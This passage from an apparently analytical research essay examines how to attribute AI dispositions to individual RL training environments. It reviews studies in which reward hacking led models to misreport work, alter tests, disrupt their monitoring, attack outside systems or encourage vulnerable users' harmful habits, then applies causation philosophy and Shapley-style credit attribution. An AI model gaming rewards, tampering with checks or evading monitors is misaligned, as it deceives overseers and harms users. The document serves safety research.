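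| Nothing had taught the models to see hacking as one kind of behaviour | Train on synthetic documents before half of the runs |
| Earlier safety training had separated cheating from malice | Start from checkpoints before and after safety training |
| The tests were too unlike the training | Repeat the tests with the training prompts and tools |
| The models' personas differ too much between contexts | Give the model character training before half of the runs |
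| Both models already reasoned before answering | Compare reasoning and non-reasoning versions of one model |

The easiest explanation to test is that the evaluation was too narrow, because this needs no new training. Yudelson and Ivanov have published their trained models, so anyone could put the usual misalignment questions inside a coding prompt and compare the trained and original versions. Dubiński and colleagues found that a code template could reveal misalignment that plain questions missed. If it does so here, the null result would be due more to the tests than to the models. The evidence also includes negative results on the agentic tests from Anthropic's experiment, but those tests don't reproduce the training prompts either.

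The effect of earlier safety training is harder to test on these models. OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS extensively before releasing it, so outsiders can't start from an earlier version. Olmo would be a better choice because its developers publish checkpoints from every stage. The experiment would be a 2×2 factorial, with safety training absent or present and exploits open or repaired. If safety training protects the model, opening the exploits should increase misalignment much more in the checkpoint without safety training.

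Yudelson and Ivanov made both of these models broadly misaligned by fine-tuning them on insecure code, which is some evidence against the idea that the models simply resist misalignment. This evidence isn't conclusive, because fine-tuning supplies harmful text that the model might never write for itself during reinforcement learning.

Researchers disagree about whether a greater variety of exploits makes misalignment more or less likely. Yudelson and Ivanov consider whether many different exploits might prevent it, because the model learns separate tricks. Golechha and colleagues instead suspect that their three exploits were so easy to memorise that the models had no need to learn anything general. An experiment that varied only the number of exploits could show who is right, but the experimenters would have to check that the models cheated about equally often, because a harder set of exploits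 might lead to less cheating.

One commenter claims that several private attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reward hacking failed and were never published. Outsiders can't check this, but it is plausible. If true, published studies overstate how often the effect occurs in a new model. Another commenter quotes a similar null result from OpenAI, but successful reward hacking remained very rare during that training, so the absence of broader misalignment is much less informative.

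### Eleven models in three environments

Eshuijs and colleagues varied the starting model more systematically. They trained 11 chat models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, separately in each of the three environments with three seeds, for a total of 99 runs. This 11 × 3 factorial design can show whether an environment's effect depends on the starting model. It can't show how the environments combine, because each run used only one.

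In Therapy Talk, the model plays a therapy chatbot for users with an ongoing problem, such as heavy drinking. In Action Advice, it plays a general assistant for users who are considering a harmful habit for the first time. In Political QA, it discusses politics, and the failure is echoing the user's views. A second language model scored how much each reply encouraged the harmful behaviour or endorsed the user's politics. Eshuijs and colleagues measured the difference in scores between users who rewarded such replies and users who didn't, and recorded its highest value during training.

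They compared this gap with model size by rank correlation, which is +1 if the largest models always have the largest gaps and −1 if they always have the smallest:

| Environment | Correlation with size | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | −0.84 | −0.63 |
| Action Advice | +0.81 | +0.90 |
| Political QA | +0.72 | +0.76 |

Larger models were safer in Therapy Talk and more exploitative in the other two environments. The average of the three correlations with size, +0.23, doesn't represent any of them well. A developer who tried these environments on a small model first would tend to overestimate how dangerous Therapy Talk would be for a large model and underestimate how dangerous Action Advice would be.

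Before training, larger models tended to have slightly smaller gaps in all three environments, though none of these correlations was significant. The reversal therefore arose during training. The 4-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models all began with no gap in Therapy Talk, but the 4-billion model's gap later rose sharply and exceeded those of the two smaller models.

Existing safety benchmarks were also poor predictors of exploitation. Safer scores on a sycophancy benchmark were strongly correlated with less exploitation in Action Advice (−0.87), but in Therapy Talk the correlation between safer scores and exploitation was +0.31 and not significant. Developers may have no reliable way to find out how an environment will affect a model other than training the model in it.

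Eshuijs and colleagues changed Action Advice step by step to resemble Therapy Talk. Calling the chatbot a therapist alone removed the positive correlation with size, but the correlation came close to Therapy Talk's only after they also described the users' vulnerability explicitly and removed clues to it from the users' writing style.

Something other than size may protect the larger chat models in Therapy Talk. Eshuijs and colleagues also trained two 7-billion-parameter base models, from the Llama 2 and Qwen families. Both became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, while 7-billion-parameter chat models showed little or no exploitation. This supports the idea that earlier safety training changes what a model learns from a flawed environment. But the chat versions had also learned to follow instructions and hold conversations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of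 safety training.

The correlations are based on only 11 models, and five of those are Qwen models of different sizes, so they aren't 11 independent cases. The results for Therapy Talk and Action Advice held up when Eshuijs and colleagues left out any one model. The Political QA result is less certain. Its correlation with model size is +0.72 for the full set, but ranges from +0.12 to +0.56 when one model is left out. Leaving out each model in turn should normally raise the correlation in some cases and lower it in others, so the two calculations may not have used the same data.

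Eshuijs and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows what would happen in a frontier model. The harm they measured is also specific to each environment, so their results don't measure broad misalignment.

### Comparing results between studies

These experiments don't form a single factorial design, so differences between their results aren't necessarily interactions with the starting model. Hacker-Opus attacked outside systems after training on hackable environments, while GPT-OSS 120B showed almost no broad misalignment. Claude may be more susceptible, but the two experiments also used different environments, training methods and tests, any of which could explain the contrast.

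The training algorithm alone can matter. Golechha and colleagues compared Olmo runs with and without a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Models trained with the penalty still learned to cheat, but they showed less misalignment and more often wrote reasoning that described an honest solution. The comparison used very few runs, and reasoning that hides a model's intentions could make misalignment harder to detect as well as less common. Eshuijs and colleagues expect the algorithm to affect how often rare harmful replies enter the training data. Their algorithm compared five replies to the same prompt, while an earlier study of similar environments selected the ten best and ten worst of 160 conversations, which gave such replies a better chance of being included.

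The grader can also be biased towards one model over another. Golechha and colleagues found that Anthropic's graders often counted gibberish, confusion and evasive answers from open models as misalignment, so the team switched to a stricter grader. Their misalignment rates are probably more accurate for small models, but they aren't comparable with the rates Anthropic published for Claude.

Both Golechha and colleagues and Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B, which makes it the closest link between the studies. In the UK study, its misalignment hardly rose in the prompted setting. With both the prompt and the documents, it learned to cheat but scored lower than the original model. Both teams found that this model changed little, although they used different environments and tests. This makes the starting model a more plausible explanation for the higher rates in Olmo. However, the model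 family alone can't explain the difference, because GPT-OSS 20B disrupted its monitoring in 18% of tests after the same prompted training.

Estimating the interaction directly would require training two models with the same algorithm on hackable and repaired versions of the same environments, then scoring them with one grader that works equally well on both models. With σ at 4 points and three runs of each of the four combinations, the standard error of the estimate would be 4.6 points. That is enough to detect a 20-point difference in how much the environment affects the two models, but not a 5-point difference.

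Until such experiments exist, an effect measured on one model applies only to that model, the rest of its training and the tests used. A developer can use a published result to decide which environments to examine first. But the developer should measure an environment's effect on the checkpoint that will train on it before keeping it because it didn't harm GPT-OSS or removing it because it harmed Olmo.

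## What does it mean to say that one environment caused a disposition?

Suppose a developer has trained a model on each possible mix of environments, with enough seeds to know each f(S) precisely. Two people could still disagree about whether environment A caused the model to misreport its work, because they mean different things by "caused". Philosophers have studied cases with the same structure, such as a fire with two independent sources. Their answers differ most when either environment alone is enough or when both are necessary, which are also the cases where add-one and leave-one-out effects differ.

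### No effect on removal, no cause

The simplest answer is that A caused the misreporting if the model would not have misreported without A. *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, from a university course, gives the philosopher J. L. Mackie's precise version, in which one event was necessary in the circumstances for another if the two are distinct, both happened, and the second would not have happened without the first. For a trained model, the circumstances are the rest of the mix, so on this definition the leave-one-out effect determines whether A caused the misreporting.

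When both environments are necessary, both count as causes under this test, because removing either would have prevented the misreporting. When either is enough on its own, neither counts as a cause, because the model would still have misreported without it. That is hard to accept, since the model misreports 18 points more often than at baseline and nothing else in the mix could explain the rise. Philosophers call this second case overdetermination, and the course notes list it among the problems Mackie himself recognised.

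A defender of the test can apply it to groups of environments. Removing A and B together lowers the rate by 18 points, so the pair counts as a cause even if neither does alone. But any larger group that contains both also counts as a cause, including the whole mix, so the developer has to look for the smallest groups that make a difference. In the earlier mix, X is enough to cause misreporting and Y and Z cause it only together, so the smallest groups whose removal stops it are {X, Y} and {X, Z}. The developer can use this list to choose a repair, but not to tell whether X did more than Y to cause the misreporting.

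### A necessary part of a sufficient condition

*Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) starts from a house fire that experts blame on a short-circuit. The short-circuit was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the fire, including flammable material nearby and the lack of a working sprinkler. It was not sufficient alone, and it was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. Mackie calls such a cause an INUS condition, "an insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient".

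Saying that a factor caused a particular event also requires that the factor and the rest of its sufficient set were present, and that no sufficient set without that factor was present. Suppose environment A teaches a model to alter tests and environment B teaches it to hide failures. If the model misreports only after learning both, A and B each count as a cause. If either environment is enough, neither counts, because the other was also present. Mackie's example is a barn that lightning strikes just as a tramp drops a burning cigarette into the same straw. He thinks we would hesitate to say that either one caused the fire, although we can say that one or the other did. He considers ordinary usage unclear here, so we are free to adopt a rule that calls each a cause.

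A general causal claim can be true even when other sets of environments are also sufficient to produce the disposition. So "Environments like A cause misreporting" can be true even if "A caused this model's misreporting" isn't. A developer who finds a large add-one effect and no leave-one-out effect has evidence for the first claim and against the second, and the two results don't conflict.

Mackie also discusses a man whose condition at four o'clock guarantees a fatal stroke, but who has an unrelated heart attack just before the stroke is due. If the heart attack prevents the stroke, it is the cause of death, even though he would have died at the same time without it. The same can happen in a training run that has A as one stage and B as a later one. By the time the model reaches B, it cheats on every attempt and always gets full reward. All the attempts in each group then score the same,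 so GRPO makes no update and the model learns nothing from B. A caused the cheating, but the model would have cheated just as much without A, because it would have learned to cheat from B instead. The values of f(S) could be identical to those in a run where the model learned to cheat from both A and B. Even a complete table of rates may therefore not show which environments caused the cheating, though a log of when cheating began in each environment could.

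Mackie also uses the idea of a causal field, the range of cases within which a cause has to make a difference. Asking what caused a man's skin cancer might mean asking why he has it now and didn't before, or why he has it and other men exposed to the same radiation don't. Radiation can explain the first difference but not the second, since all the men were exposed. Likewise, a hackable environment might explain why a model cheats when its predecessor didn't, but not why one run in *Steering RL Training* learned to hack while two others with the same environment and penalty did not. In *Cause and Context*, Kaiserman (2016) defends the related view that context helps determine what a causal claim means.

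Mackie's account mostly concerns outcomes that either happen or don't, whereas a disposition is a rate. An experimenter can set a threshold, but the answer can then depend on which threshold they choose. Suppose a model misreports 2% of the time at baseline, and each of three environments adds 6 percentage points without interacting. Training on all three gives a rate of 20%, and training on any two gives 14%. Any two environments are enough to pass a 10% threshold, so removing one doesn't change the result, but all three are necessary to pass a 15% threshold. The environments have the same effects in both cases, so it seems better to ask how much each one contributed.

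### Bricks and mortar

The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that there is often no answer to how much each cause contributed to an outcome. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, Lewontin (1974) imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't tell who contributed more by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. He argues that it makes just as little sense to ask how much of a plant's height is due to fertiliser and how much to water.

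When two environments are both necessary, like the mortar and the bricks in a wall, there is no fact about how many of the 18 points came from altering tests and how many from hiding it. Lewontin allows one exception, for additive effects. If A always adds 3 points and B always adds 5, then A contributed 3 of the 8 points, just as one man might have laid 300 of 800 bricks.

Lewontin's target was a statistical method that seems to avoid the problem. Analysis of variance doesn't ask what share of a plant's height is due to its genes. It asks what share of the variation in height across a population is due to differences in genes. Lewontin objects that the result depends on which genes and growing conditions happen to be common in that population. The code scores from Li and colleagues show the same thing. Variance here is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean:

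| Mixes included | Variance of the code score | Share due to code training | Share due to math training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 90 | 42% | 15% |
| The four without puzzles | 20 | 93% | 1% |
| The four with puzzles | 153 | 43% | 31% |

Math seems to matter only in mixes that include puzzles. Including puzzles in every mix removes one source of variation, yet it raises the variance from 90 to 153. Lewontin warns that the same can happen in genetics, where holding growing conditions constant can increase the variation in a trait.

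He thinks biologists should study the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for each combination of genes and conditions. He replotted data on the survival of fruit fly larvae, and many of the lines for different genetic types crossed as the temperature changed, so the type that survived best at one temperature often did worse at another. The equivalent for training environments is the full table of f(S), from which a developer can read the effect of any particular change.

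Elliott Sober took up the argument in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988). When two forces act on a particle in Newtonian physics, each produces its own component of the acceleration and the components add, so we can say how much each force contributed. Genes and growing conditions don't combine this way. We can still ask which made more difference, but we have to compare cases to find out, and the answer depends on which cases we choose.

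Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, describes Lewontin's point about single cases as widely accepted, and argues that analysis of variance is also a poor way to compare causes across a population. An alternative is to measure a cause's strength as the difference between the outcome with it and the outcome with a specified replacement, against a specified background. Add-one and leave-one-out effects are measures of this kind.

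Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, complains that Lewontin's examples blur the difference between a statistical effect and a measurable factor, such as temperature. The complaint also applies to training, because the effect of an environment is the effect of its tasks, tools and scoring rule together. A developer who finds that an environment adds 8 points still doesn't know whether the loophole in the scoring was responsible. To find out, the developer would have to compare the environment with a repaired version.

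### Dividing the credit anyway

People sometimes need to divide a total even when the facts don't determine each share, for example to split a payment. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group of players earns together. Here, the environments are the players and the change from f(∅) to f(all) is the earnings.

To find an environment's Shapley value, take its effect on every background and average the effects within each size of background. Then average those averages. For code training in Li and colleagues' experiment, the steps are:

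| Other kinds of training in the mix | Effects of code | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +6.49 | +6.49 |
| 1 | +10.83, +3.53 | +7.18 |
| 2 | +28.73 | +28.73 |

The mean of the three averages is +14.13, which is code's Shapley value. The same calculation gives −5.72 for math and −2.25 for puzzles. Apart from rounding, the three values sum to +6.17, the change in the code score from the untrained model to the full mix. These scores seem to come from single runs, and one may reflect a formatting failure, so the values are more useful as an example of the method than as estimates of each environment's effect.

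We can get the same result by imagining that we build the mix one environment at a time. Each environment gets credit for the change it makes when we add it, and its Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders. These orders are used only to calculate credit. The effect of training on one domain before another is a separate question, which *When Domains Interact* (2026) studies for reasoning tasks.

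Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, list the four axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies. Applied to environments, they are:

- **Dummy player:** an environment that changes the rate by the same amount on every background gets exactly that amount.
- **Symmetry:** two environments that have the same effect on every background get equal values.
- **Linearity:** if a score is a weighted sum of two others, such as chat and agentic tests, its values are the same weighted sum of theirs.
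- **Efficiency:** the values sum to the total change.

The efficiency axiom, which requires the values to sum to the total, is needed to single out Shapley's weights. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, reject leave-one-out effects as unfair on the basis of three conditions, which are close to the first three axioms, and state that these conditions alone lead to the Shapley formula, up to a constant. But leave-one-out effects satisfy all three conditions, as does every other measure in the family that Wang and Jia call semivalues, which are weighted averages of an environment's effects over different backgrounds.

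There is a second way to compute the Shapley value that makes it easier to judge whether it is fair. It gives each environment its add-one effect, half of each two-way interaction it takes part in, and a third of each three-way interaction, with every interaction measured on the emptiest background. For code, this is

6.49 + 4.34/2 − 2.96/2 + 20.86/3 = 14.13

The three-way interaction is +20.86 because code training removes nearly all the harm that math and puzzles do together. The Shapley value still assigns a third of the credit for this to math and a third to puzzles, because the removal can happen only when all three are present. The axioms require this equal split, but the experiment doesn't show that math and puzzles each did a third of the work of removing the harm.

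### The main effect as a share

Another semivalue, the Banzhaf value, averages an environment's effect over all backgrounds with equal weight. This is the definition of the main effect in a factorial design, so we already have the Banzhaf values for the code score:

| Measure | Code | Math | Puzzles | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-one | +6.49 | −3.23 | +3.89 | +7.15 |
| Leave-one-out | +28.73 | −1.25 | −1.43 | +26.05 |
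| Banzhaf (main effect) | +12.40 | −7.46 | −3.99 | +0.95 |
| Shapley | +14.13 | −5.72 | −2.25 | +6.17 |

The Banzhaf values sum to about 1 point, not 6.17. The value for each of the three environments includes only a quarter of the three-way interaction, so the sum omits the remaining quarter, which is 5.2 points.

The shortfall can be much larger. In the earlier example of eight hackable environments, any one of which is enough to raise misreporting by 18 points, each has a Banzhaf value of only 0.14 points. The Shapley values are 2.25 points each, so they at least sum to the full 18 points.

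Researchers disagree about whether the values assigned to environments should sum to the total effect, a property called efficiency. Wang and Jia report the argument that efficiency is unnecessary in machine learning, since many uses depend only on how the values rank. That is reasonable for deciding which environments to inspect first, but dividing the total effect among environments requires values that sum to it.

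### Interaction indices

Shapley and Banzhaf values can't distinguish a case where either environment alone is enough from one where both are necessary, because A and B get +9 points each in both cases. Any symmetric division of the 18 points would have the same limitation.

In 1999, Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens used interaction indices to extend the Shapley and Banzhaf values from single players, here environments, to groups. For a pair, the index averages the pair's interaction over backgrounds, which are the sets of other environments in the mix. The Banzhaf version weights all backgrounds equally, so it matches the two-way interaction in a factorial analysis. The Shapley version gives each size of background the same total weight. With three environments, the two versions agree because a pair has only two backgrounds, one of each size.

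The index therefore separates the two cases, at −18 and +18 points. A negative index means that the two environments tend to duplicate each other, and a positive one that they tend to reinforce each other. For the mix in which X is enough and Y and Z are enough together, all the measures are:

| Measure | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-one | +18 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | +13.5 | +4.5 | +4.5 |
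| Shapley | +12 | +3 | +3 |

The interaction index is +9 for Y and Z, and −9 for X with either of them. Together with the single values, these indices show that Y and Z work as a pair and that X duplicates what they do. But an index is an average, so the index for math and puzzles on the code score doesn't show how much their interaction depends on code training.

### Values for training data

Most work on dividing credit in machine learning concerns training examples. Ghorbani and Zou applied the Shapley value to the labelled examples used in supervised learning. They found that mislabelled examples tended to have low values, so inspecting examples from the lowest value up revealed the errors sooner than inspecting them in order of their leave-one-out effects.

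In their example closest to training environments, the players were whole data sources. They used records from 22 British health centres to train a model that predicted cancer. One centre, in Nottingham, had a clearly negative value for colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor in the data as a whole, but in the Nottingham records the patients with and without a diagnosis didn't differ significantly in age. Ghorbani and Zou suspect that this explains the negative value. They also stress that a value depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the training set, so it isn't a fixed property of the data.

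Computing exact values for eight environments requires scores for all 256 mixes. Ghorbani and Zou save runs by sampling random orders and stopping partway through an order once the score is close to that of the full set, reasoning that later additions usually matter less. This shortcut would be risky for environments. Suppose it were applied to Li and colleagues' scores with a tolerance of 2.5 points, adding puzzles, then math, then code. Puzzles alone score 71.35 and the full mix scores 73.63, so the procedure would stop after puzzles and record zero for math and code. Yet adding math lowers the score by 26.45 points, and then adding code raises it by 28.73.

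Variation between seeds also makes the values less reliable. Wang and Jia estimated values for 20 images in five runs that differed only in their training seeds, then measured how well the rankings agreed. A rank correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no agreement:

| Measure | Average rank correlation between runs |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.001 |
| Shapley | 0.038 |
| Banzhaf | 0.856 |

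They also prove that the Banzhaf value tolerates the largest errors in f before the ranking of two clearly different items can reverse. Their formulas show that, with eight items, the Banzhaf value tolerates errors 8 times as large as leave-one-out does, and the Shapley value tolerates errors about 4.4 times as large as leave-one-out does.

Part of this advantage comes from using more models. Banzhaf and Shapley values for eight environments draw on 256 mixes, while leave-one-out effects need only nine. With 256 runs, an experimenter could train each of those nine mixes 28 times. The images are also harder to rank, because one image among thousands has a tiny effect, while an environment may have a large one. Even a stable ranking doesn't help if it ranks the wrong quantity for the decision.

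### Does a share predict anything?

The Shapley value of puzzles for the code score is −2.25 points. Adding puzzles changed the score by +3.89, −19.33, +0.93 or −1.43 points, depending on which other environments were in the mix, so the Shapley value doesn't match the effect in any of the four cases. Lewontin similarly complained that analysis of variance has "no predictive reliability" for what would happen if someone changed the causes.

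Acting on the shares could waste a developer's effort. Removing math and puzzles raises the code score by only 0.32 points, from 73.63 to 73.95, although adding their negative values predicts a gain of 7.97. Code's value of +14.13 understates its effect in the full mix, where removing it lowers the score by 28.73 points.

The reply is that a share summarises the effects of many interventions instead of predicting the effect of one. Ghorbani and Zou describe the value of a data source as approximately the contribution it is expected to make when added to any subset of the rest. A developer who doesn't know which mix an environment will join could reasonably use an average over possible mixes.

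That defence holds only if the average covers the mixes the developer might use. The Banzhaf value gives most of its weight to mixes that contain about half the environments. With 80 environments, about 95% of its weight is on mixes that contain 31 to 48 of the other 79. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every size, from no other environments to all 79. A developer who always trains on nearly all 80 should average over large mixes only, instead of using either value.

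Shapley values are safer for choosing between environments if the environments' effects add on some scale, such as log-odds. The environment that adds more on that scale then raises the rate more on every background, so it also has the larger Shapley value. If an environment raises the rate on one background and lowers it on another, the environment with the larger Shapley value may raise the rate less on some backgrounds. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) examines when Shapley values help and when they mislead in selecting training examples.

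### Which quantity answers which question

For most practical decisions, a developer doesn't need to divide the credit:

| Question | Quantity to use |
|---|---|
| Should we remove this environment? | Its leave-one-out effect on the current mix |
| Should we admit a new environment? | Its add-one effect, with the current mix as the baseline |
| Why does the model have this disposition? | The rates for the mixes that differ in the suspected environments |
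| Who should bear the cost? | Shapley values, as one consideration among several |

When testing removal, the developer should apply the replacement rule they will use in practice. If no single removal has an effect, they should also test removing groups of environments.

When a developer is considering a single new environment, its add-one effect on the current mix equals its leave-one-out effect on the enlarged mix, because both are f(current mix with the new environment) − f(current mix). If the developer tests several candidates, they should also train on the current mix with all the accepted ones added, in case they interact.

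An explanation has to describe how the environments combine. "Either A or B is enough" and "A and B are both necessary" are good explanations, and establishing either one takes four rates: with neither environment, with A alone, with B alone and with both. "A and B each contributed 9 points" is compatible with both explanations. To find out which environment produced the disposition first, the developer also needs the training logs.

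Responsibility is harder because it belongs to people and companies rather than environments. Suppose a developer buys environments A and B from two suppliers, and either one alone is enough to cause misreporting. Each supplier can truthfully say that removing its environment would have changed nothing. Shapley values assign 9 points to each, so the suppliers can't both escape responsibility.

Shapley values also depend on how tasks are grouped into environments. If A's supplier had delivered its tasks as two environments, each still enough to cause the misreporting, there would be three interchangeable environments with 6 points each. The supplier's share would rise from 9 points to 12, even though the model trained on the same tasks. The parties would have to agree on what counts as one environment before using Shapley values to divide a payment or a penalty.

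The law doesn't treat every necessary factor as a cause either. Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, discusses H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's view that courts rely on an everyday distinction between necessary factors that count as causes and those that don't. The model's ability to edit files may be as necessary for tampering as the loophole is, but few people would blame the file editor. Strassfeld's *Causal Comparisons* considers whether courts could apportion liability by comparing causes, and first distinguishes several meanings of "a more important cause". Suppose that, in the case where both environments are necessary, the supplier of the coding tasks had promised that the model couldn't alter the tests, while the supplier of the report-writing tasks delivered what the developer ordered. The suppliers probably wouldn't be equally responsible, even though their environments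 would have equal Shapley values. The developer may also bear some responsibility, because it chose the mix and decided which tests to run before release.

### How to state a claim about one environment

"Environment A causes misreporting" leaves out most of what a reader would need to check the claim or use it. A better version, with invented numbers, is:

> In reinforcement learning of model M on a mix of ten environments, replacing environment A with a repaired version for the same number of steps lowered the rate of misreporting in agentic coding tests from 20% to 12%. The standard error of this 8-percentage-point drop was 3.3 points, based on three runs of each mix.

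The background is model M and the other nine environments. The replacement rule is to substitute a repaired version of A, so the 8 points measure the effect of the flaw, not of the tasks. The result could have been different if the developer had instead given A's training steps to the other nine environments. The evaluation context is agentic coding, so the result doesn't cover chat. The scale is percentage points, but the sentence includes both rates, so readers can convert them to log-odds.

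Shortening this to "A caused 40% of the misreporting" would be a mistake, even though 8 is 40% of 20, because shares calculated this way can add up to more than 100%. If repairing environment B instead lowered the rate from 20% to 6%, B would have caused 70% by the same reasoning, and the two would account for 110% of the misreporting.
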